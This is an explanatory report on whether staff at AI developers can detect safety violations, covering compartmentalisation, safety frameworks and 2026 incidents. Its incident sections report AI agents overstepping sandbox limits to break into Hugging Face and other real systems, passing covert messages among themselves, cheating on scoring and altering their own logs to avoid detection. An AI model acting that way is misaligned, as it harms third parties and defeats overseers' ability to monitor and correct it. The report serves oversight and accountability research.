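# Whether employees of AI developers can detect safety violations, and how to reward those who report them

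## What counts as a safety violation and who could notice it

The companies that build the largest AI models have published promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back or add safeguards to any model that has them. Outsiders can check little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and names protection for whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing from inside an organisation, as one way to fill the gap. But protecting or paying whistleblowers helps only if some employee can see enough to notice a violation. At a large developer, separate teams train, test and release each model, and rules against leaks can keep each team from seeing what the others do.

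### From fact to report

In March, a hypothetical company's training team gives its evaluation team a checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. The evaluation team tests whether the checkpoint can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The results stay under the limits in the company's safety framework, the published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The release team receives an approval. Meanwhile, the training team trains the model for another five weeks, mainly to make it better at long programming tasks, and in May the company releases the later version without new tests.

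Nobody in this story has lied. The training team knows about the five weeks and assumes that the evaluators tested the final version. The evaluators know which checkpoint they tested and assume that customers got the same one. The release team sees an approval with the model's name on it. A safety violation is an AI developer's breach of a safety duty that comes from law, its own framework or a public commitment. If the company had promised to test the version it releases, it has committed a safety violation, even though no single employee has seen it happen.

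To report such a violation, a person must first know the facts, which here means knowing both the tested and the released version. They must then recognise the facts as a violation, which requires knowing what the company promised. Finally, they must decide to report it, within the company or to a regulator, at the risk of being dismissed or losing company shares. Detectability is the chance that at least one person inside the organisation both knows the facts and recognises them as a violation.

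A reward, paid to someone whose report leads to a fine or a correction, mainly affects the decision to report, because it gives an employee money to weigh against the risk. It can also have some effect before that decision, since an employee who might be paid has a reason to read the framework closely and to ask a colleague on another team which checkpoint she tested. But it does not give the evaluator access to the training log. In the hypothetical company, even a ten-million-dollar reward produces no additional reports as long as nobody compares the two versions.

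### Where safety duties come from, and how vague they are

Much of the law on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, relies on documents that the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the two main regimes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. In the European Union, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Companies also take on duties through public commitments, which range from joint pledges, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul,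 to a single company's statement about a single model.

An employee who wants to know whether something is a violation will usually have to read a company policy, and the policies are hard to apply. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve such policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the benchmark comes from industries with decades more practice. The wording of the policies matters more to an employee than the scores do. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as large as pausing development, and many set their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Stelling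 and colleagues conclude that such commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. They add that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

Suppose the hypothetical company had promised new tests after any "substantial" increase in a model's abilities. An engineer on the training team knows about the five extra weeks and has read the framework, but she still cannot say whether the increase was substantial, because the company did not run the tests that would measure it. If the company had instead promised to run the full set of tests on the exact version it released, she could have recognised the violation by comparing the date of the tests with the date that version was finished.

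Safety commitments can also be vague in less obvious ways. Several companies measure acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already released, so an employee would need to know about other firms' models to judge her own firm's conduct. Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes weakening a commitment without a change log, so an employee has to find out which version applied at the time of the conduct in question.

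Even if commitments were clearly worded, some violations would still be hard to notice. Stelling and colleagues recommend writing each commitment in "if-then" form, so that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. Evaluators hold the risk measurement, while security or safeguards staff hold the protection measurement.

Recognizing a violation takes work even for professionals. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its framework. In the more ambitious versions, the reviewers first translate the framework into a list of specific controls, which an engineer does not have, and then check the controls one at a time.

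They also separate compliance, whether a company does what its framework requires, from adequacy, whether doing so would keep the risk acceptable. A safety violation is a failure of compliance. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* illustrates the gap between the two with a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. A tester who saw all of this might be rightly alarmed and still have no breach of law to report. If no law was broken, the release is a safety violation only if it broke a promise the company had made.

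### Who holds which fact

Five kinds of violation cover most of what an employee might have to report. The table's entries are inferred from how large developers usually divide the work, and companies will differ in the details.

| Violation | Who holds which fact | Could one person see the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or weakened evaluation | Evaluators know which tests ran and how much effort went into them. Governance staff know which tests the framework requires. Managers know why the schedule shrank. | Often. An evaluator who has read the framework can compare the two. Someone who ran one test out of twenty may not know that another never took place. |
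| Tested checkpoint differs from the released one | The training team knows of the later training. Evaluators know which version they tested. Deployment engineers know which version runs on the servers. The release team has an approval. | Seldom. It takes access to the evaluation records and also to the training or deployment records. |
| Unreported incident | Security and monitoring staff know what happened. Lawyers and policy staff know whether the company notified the authorities. | Seldom below senior level. The engineer who saw the incident does not normally see what the company sent to a regulator. |
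| False public statement | Technical staff know the true state of the system. Communications staff know how the statement came about. | Often. Anyone can read the statement, so one contrary fact from inside is enough. |
| Internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it) without the required safeguards | Many employees know that they use the model. Evaluators know how capable it is. Security staff know which controls are running. Governance staff know which controls that level of capability calls for. | Sometimes. A security engineer who also knows the test results could. Most users see only a tool that works. |

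Violations are easier to detect when fewer of the necessary facts are private. When a developer makes a false public statement, or skips a test named in its public framework, one of the two facts needed to detect the violation is already public, so a single employee who knows the other can recognize it. A mismatched checkpoint or an unreported incident is harder to detect because the relevant facts are held in different departments and nothing prompts anyone to compare them.

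Sweeping public claims are easy for insiders to refute but hard to confirm. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports OpenAI's announcement that it monitors its Astra model for risky actions whenever the model acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Confirming this would require knowing about every such use, whereas an engineer could refute it with one unmonitored run and enough knowledge of the monitoring system to be sure the system missed the run.

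Internal deployment has the most witnesses, but perhaps the fewest who would see anything wrong with it. It also covers some of the most powerful systems. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing a report by the news site Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply from the same reporting: "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Customers and outside researchers cannot test a model they cannot access, so employees are almost the only possible source of reports about this kind of violation.

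Seniority is only a limited help in noticing violations. Homewood and colleagues start from the premise that the people who implement a framework know things unknown to nearly everyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees with limited visibility. A board member can demand any company document, but in the hypothetical case he or she would first have to suspect that two version numbers differ.

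### Why developers divide the work

Information is divided among employees partly because of the size of the company. Someone who spends the year on data pipelines has no need to read evaluation reports, even if no rule forbids it. Homewood and colleagues warn that information scattered across teams can prolong even an official review by people whose whole job is to collect it.

The rest is deliberate. Compartmentalisation, the restriction of information to those who need it for their own task, protects two kinds of asset. One is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, examined that threat in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack.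 In its newsletter, RAND listed reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights among the steps that companies could take right away.

The other asset is know-how, meaning the techniques by which developers make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND work to these techniques. They halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but techniques are in chat messages and people's heads, and one may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation or to fit on a screen that a visitor walks past. The experts RAND consulted agreed that protecting techniques requires compartmentalisation, and the report lists having fewer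 "individuals with complete knowledge" as one of the aims.

Trade secret law also encourages developers to limit what their employees can read. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A company that let all its staff read everything would find it harder to show a court that it had made those efforts. Developers also have employees sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share confidential information outside the company. Broad agreements can deter whistleblowers even where a court might refuse to enforce them.

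When a company shares information widely with its staff, spies can see the same things as conscientious employees, and criminal charges support this security concern. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* notes that US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The court filing also accuses him of using an AI tool meant for staff to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

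Secrecy can also serve safety, because someone who steals a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues therefore treat measures against theft as part of a good framework. A developer that gave staff broad access to its systems so they could watch for violations might itself commit a violation by making theft easier.

### What restricted access does to a would-be reporter

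Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last, and follow one request through all five. The request comes from Dr. Chen, a data researcher at a fictional company, who wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the choice of data.

- At level 1, ordinary good corporate security, she opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe.
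- At level 2 she asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary.
- At level 3 the teams have codenames and separate nondisclosure agreements. A cleared colleague writes a summary with the techniques left out, and the monitoring system raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged anything before.
- At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.
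- At level 5 she does not know who works on the other team. Her request passes through an administrative channel, and the answer arrives on a physical storage device under the eyes of two people.

If the evaluator from the hypothetical case were in Dr. Chen's place and the same rules covered training records, she could look up at level 1 whether training continued after her tests, and nobody would pay attention. From level 2 onward, she would have to ask, and her manager would learn that she had asked. At level 3, her agreement might forbid her to compare notes with a friend on the training team at all. If she started collecting records from several teams in one folder, as a careful person would to document a mismatch, she would produce the pattern that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want monitoring systems to flag, because a thief would do the same.

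The RAND report does include whistleblowers in its scheme. From level 2 upwards, a company should have a way for staff to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. That wording covers a colleague who leaks but does not mention an employer who skips a test. The mix of expertise at the project's workshop may partly explain this, since only one of the 20 participants had a background in AI safety and one in AI research. The participants disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures justify the harm to productivity and collaboration. The report does not list the loss of internal oversight, another drawback of these measures, among the points of dispute.

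The levels describe what a given degree of protection would take, not what companies do. The best-documented practice at a named developer is "information tenting" at OpenAI, which the Financial Times reported in July 2025 from unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing that report, says that only staff whom OpenAI had cleared for a project could see its information, and that the rule restricted the sharing of code, data and even conversations between teams. During work on o1, a model released in 2024 and codenamed "Strawberry", staff could discuss the project only with cleared colleagues, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* also reports. By McKay's account, the tightening began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI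 believed had drawn on its own. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI had since begun to clear more people for the specific things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

All four accounts go back to one newspaper story, so they count as one piece of evidence. None of them mentions whether the tents kept evaluators away from training records. But five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that some employees had complained for years about how widely information circulated. Both descriptions may be accurate, for different projects or different years. An OpenAI engineer with access to the code may well have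 been able to see more than the word "tenting" suggests. That openness is now shrinking. One source said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

How much this secrecy hinders detection depends on which information a company restricts, and the RAND authors leave that choice to each organisation. To catch the violation in the hypothetical case, an employee needs to know only whether two files are the same, and can do without the training recipe or the weights. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes, would show this without revealing the contents. A company could show every employee the hash of each tested and each released version, with the dates and the list of tests. Some of these records have commercial value, since Homewood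 and colleagues count release schedules among the information that a company would not want to leak, but the company could withhold them until release day.

That solution fails when the secret is itself the safety problem. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about its models' architectures, or internal designs. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this, and say that they had warned colleagues about possible new architectures that would make models harder to understand or control. When Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access like that of its own employees, it withheld model architectures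 because it judged the risk of a leak too high. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning impossible to monitor, and the company had promised to monitor it, only the few people cleared to see the design could recognise the violation.

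## Incidents at AI developers, who noticed them and when

Real incidents at AI developers, most of which came to light in 2026, are less clear-cut than the case of the hypothetical company, where a violation stays hidden because no employee has all the facts. In one incident, employees had important facts for weeks before anyone in charge understood them, and in another the facts were in files that nobody had opened. Three dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer learned of it, and when people outside the company did. The second is the hardest to establish, because an engineer can know something that the head of security does not.

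Most of the incidents were accidents that nobody at the company intended. An accident is also a safety violation if the company had a duty to prevent it, report it or stop work afterwards. For some of these incidents, people still disagree about whether the company had such a duty.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it did not plan to release. Both ran as agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff had seen before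 the break-in.

The earliest sighting came around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a makeshift message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network traffic. Staff traced the traffic to the cybersecurity test and the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. After another alert the next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July.

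At that point, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED, which quotes him, asked why the employees who did know had apparently not told him. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

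The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the internet, which is true of one team. The company had more than six weeks' notice of a closely related problem if that team's knowledge counts as the company's, but no notice if the company knew only once the heads of incident response understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers both readings by reporting that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

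The team in May knew that a rule about internet access had been broken. It may have had no reason to think the head of security would want to hear about it, since agents trying odd shortcuts is an everyday nuisance in this work. A reward for reporting violations might not have changed that. No attack had taken place by then, and perhaps no published commitment had been broken, so an employee reading its terms could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to claim.

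### How OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity on its research systems. Responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours later, still with no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

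On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which he compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

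So the two companies identified the attacker by sharing what each knew, much as the evaluator and the training engineer in the hypothetical company would have had to do. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and had OpenAI's server name in its evidence, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved. Neither had the other's information until an OpenAI responder sent a routine request about passwords.

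Even after that, OpenAI had trouble keeping track of its model versions. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found one more checkpoint from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too. The responders to the company's most serious incident had overlooked a running checkpoint for six days, so an ordinary employee has little chance of knowing which versions are in use.

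### Too much for people to read

The July tests also produced more text than any team could follow. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general wrote on 4 August, quotes press reports in which four people familiar with the company's practices say that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The letter also quotes a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Both claims are second-hand, but they fit what outside investigators encountered when they tried to reconstruct the events.

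OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they found about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators had AI models do most of the reading. They estimated that analysing the records took about $400,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

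OpenAI now plans to rely on automated monitors as well. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, in what is called a chain of thought, and another model can scan that text for signs of cheating or intrusion. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so it probably overstates how well the monitor would have done. OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event, and to have them pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

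A monitor can show an employee a fact they would never have found by reading. Responders must then interpret the alert. On 27 June, they had the right alert but let the test continue.

### What outsiders could check

Much of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and the company's handling of the warnings were outside their scope. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. They could not query the research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had shut off access to it.

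OpenAI's admission that a team saw the problem in May is easier to believe because the company had little to gain from it. But nobody outside the company has established which team it was, whom it told, or whether anyone argued for stopping the tests. Those facts would show whether the failure was in seeing the problem, recognising it or reporting it. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its first detailed account in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, without the written report that usually accompanies such a disclosure. According to Platformer, no rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it eventually did.

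### Accident or violation

OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, and the escape was an accident. It is harder to say what OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required next. The framework reserves its highest risk level, "Critical", for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has promised to halt development of any model that reaches this level until it has specified suitable safeguards.

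Several specialists quoted by Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, thought the research model had reached the threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the text. But he noted that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, the day her article appeared and twelve days after the attack had ended.

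The attorneys general instead wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. An engineer at OpenAI who watched the agents at work would have seen the most dramatic facts in the case, but she could still have been unsure whether they amounted to a violation, because that depended on a phrase about severity.

### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

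OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which a model had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

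Once Anthropic looked, it needed about a day. At least twelve weeks had passed between the earliest incidents and the start of the search.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and each relied on an assumption it had not checked with the other. Anthropic says that neither company knew the connection was open until the review.

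One of the organisations was the target of four runs, and in all four the model recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real system. An employee who read any of those transcripts to the end would have had a strong hint of the incident. But only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved in the three incidents, so an employee who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six.

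Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The automated security system of PyPI, a public registry of Python programs, caught part of one incident. It removed malicious software about an hour after a model had uploaded it, by which time the software had run on 15 computers. Apparently nobody traced the software to Anthropic as a result, and Anthropic informed PyPI after its own review.

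Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It lists precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, such as checking every path to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs in real time. In doing so it admits carelessness, but it names no published commitment that it broke, and the break-ins were accidents on the facts it gives.

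### Slower disclosures

OpenAI took longer to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It happened in June 2026 and OpenAI knew about it in August, but the government heard only on 10 September, at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it connected its agents with the attack there, although Hugging Face had already gone public and OpenAI was asking for help with credentials.

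An incident in a test of Google's Gemini model in May became public in September, when the company confirmed it only after a press report. The press played a larger role in this case than in the others.

WIRED reports similar episodes with models from Meta and from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

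In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and acted to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Investigators of ordinary corporate wrongdoing face the same difficulty with human culprits. OpenAI found that models in its cybersecurity test sometimes tried to erase or alter their own logs, mainly to fool the software that scored them. An employee who relies on such a log needs a way to check that it is intact.

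### Mistakes inside training

Hugging Face could notice that someone had broken into its servers, but no outsider can detect an error in how a company trains a model. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model learns to exploit it.

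After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the records of millions of attempts and found several such flaws. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a good score, so training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced unauthorised messages between agents. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of these messages hardly changed, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

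An employee watching only the overall rate would have seen nothing unusual. WIRED reports that, according to OpenAI, more than a hundred of the test's tasks were impossible to solve, so a persistent agent could get a good score only by cheating. Whoever set up the tasks could in principle have discovered the faulty ones, and whoever watched the agents could have seen the cheating, but explaining the problem required both facts.

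Anthropic disclosed a different kind of error in April 2026, in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, the scoring software had access to the model's written reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released to customers in February, weeks before the disclosure.

The error matters because developers read that reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do. If the reasoning influences the score, the model may learn to write whatever scores well and leave its actual plans out. Nobody can tell from a few conversations with the finished model whether this has happened. To catch the error, someone had to be able to read the training code and know that the scorer was not supposed to see the reasoning. Whether the error was a violation depends on what Anthropic had promised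 about its training, and written promises can easily fail to cover such a mistake.

### Two older cases at OpenAI

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the model's release. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to approve such tests in advance, and it had not approved this one. The New York Times published the claim in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that others had told him about the test. Microsoft disputed his account at the time.

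In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey describes how the board's independent members found out about the missing approval. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The meeting had lasted for hours, and the executives had not mentioned the missing approval.

If these accounts are right, the test clearly violated a safety procedure, though an internal one that the public could not have read. The violation was easy to recognise because the rule required an approval, so an employee needed to know only that the test had started without one. By contrast, specialists who had the public facts could not agree on the phrase about severity in the Preparedness Framework. The directors had far more authority than the employee, but they learned what the employee already knew only through a chance meeting.

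The other case concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take that equity away. OpenAI withdrew the terms and released former employees from them.

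The agreements show how a company can keep a fact from its own staff without hiding technical information, though they were not themselves a safety violation. Employees saw the terms only when they were leaving, and those who signed could not warn colleagues who were still there. The terms came out after some people, including Kokotajlo, refused to sign and accepted that they might lose their equity.

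In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow open criticism, to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for employees who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it centres on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

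### A breach alleged from public documents

Outsiders can sometimes spot a possible violation without inside help. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and within about a week the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks.

The Midas Project compared two public documents, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, which is the safety report released with the model. The system card states that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity risk, the level below Critical. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

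OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that the model had not shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

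The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked an ability that the company cannot measure, and that an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for autonomous work. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

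In the system card's discussion of simulated cyberattacks, OpenAI writes that the results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", which counts somewhat against the company's defence. But an improvement can still fall short of a threshold, and OpenAI also reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The allegation is plausible but unproven. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

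The Midas Project noticed the problem quickly because the promise and the risk rating were public. It could not settle the matter because the evidence on autonomy, and whatever the Safety Advisory Group had said about it, remained inside OpenAI. An employee with access to those discussions could provide that information. In July, after agents had worked on Hugging Face for days without human direction, Johnston raised the point again, asking where the safeguards were for a model that plainly had long-range autonomy.

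### The delays compared

The table compares the incidents that have usable dates. Where only the month or year is known, it gives the shortest delay the dates allow.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Outsiders heard | Event to disclosure | First to notice | Violation or accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July; staff saw related signs from about 26 May | 21 July | 10 days | The victim noticed the attack; an OpenAI team saw the early signs | Accident; later duties disputed |
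| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | 10 September | At least 72 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | Victims 27 July; public 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest | Anthropic's own review | Accident |
| Google's Gemini test | May 2026 | Unclear | September | At least 93 days | Unclear; a press report led to the confirmation | Unclear |
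| GPT-4 test in India | 2022 | Unclear; the board learned from an employee | June 2024 | At least 17 months | Employees | Violation, if the reports are right |
| GPT-5.3-Codex release | February 2026 | Disputed | February 2026 | About a week | A watchdog group | Disputed |

Delays were shortest in the two cases where an outsider already had part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see damage on its own servers, and the Midas Project could read both documents. Delays lasted months where all the evidence was inside the developer or the victims had not noticed.

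Employees were early witnesses in the Hugging Face and India cases, but the public did not learn what they knew through a report to a regulator in either case. OpenAI itself disclosed what employees had seen in May, three months later. Newspapers got the India story from a former employee who had heard it from others. Automated checks picked up signs of trouble at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but people had to work out what the alerts meant.

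The true delays are probably longer than these, because a list can't include incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose three incidents happen in April, and companies discover them after one month, three months and a year. A list drawn up in October would include only the first two and give an average delay of two months, when the true average is more than five.

Which incidents come to light also depends on chance. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. If OpenAI had not, Anthropic's three break-ins might have gone undiscovered. A developer that has never searched its records has nothing to disclose, so it may look safer than one that has. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This would make the record depend less on who happened to look.

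Regular logs of agents' misbehaviour would still miss many kinds of violation. A break-in leaves traces on someone else's computers and a misbehaving agent leaves a transcript, but a skipped test or a mismatched checkpoint may leave neither. None of the cases in the table is a mismatched checkpoint, but a list of discovered incidents can't show whether developers never make that mistake or often make it without anyone comparing the records.

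## What employees say in surveys and interviews

Asking employees could reveal some information that a list of discovered incidents omits, because an engineer who has never reported anything may still know whether she could tell a tested checkpoint from a released one. So far, researchers have mostly asked AI developers' staff whether they know the reporting channel, whether they trust it and what they fear would happen if they used it. They have seldom asked whether staff have the information they need to judge if a safety violation has occurred.

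### AIWI's interviews and first survey

Most of the evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), formerly OAISIS, a Berlin non-profit that supports people at AI developers who have concerns about their work. Its founder, Karl Koch, said in an August 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that the group had talked to 170 governance researchers "and some insiders". The group's earlier post *Launching Third Opinion* (2024) mentions conversations with more than 50 people in the field. These conversations were open-ended and mostly with people outside the companies, so they can suggest what troubles insiders but not how common those concerns are.

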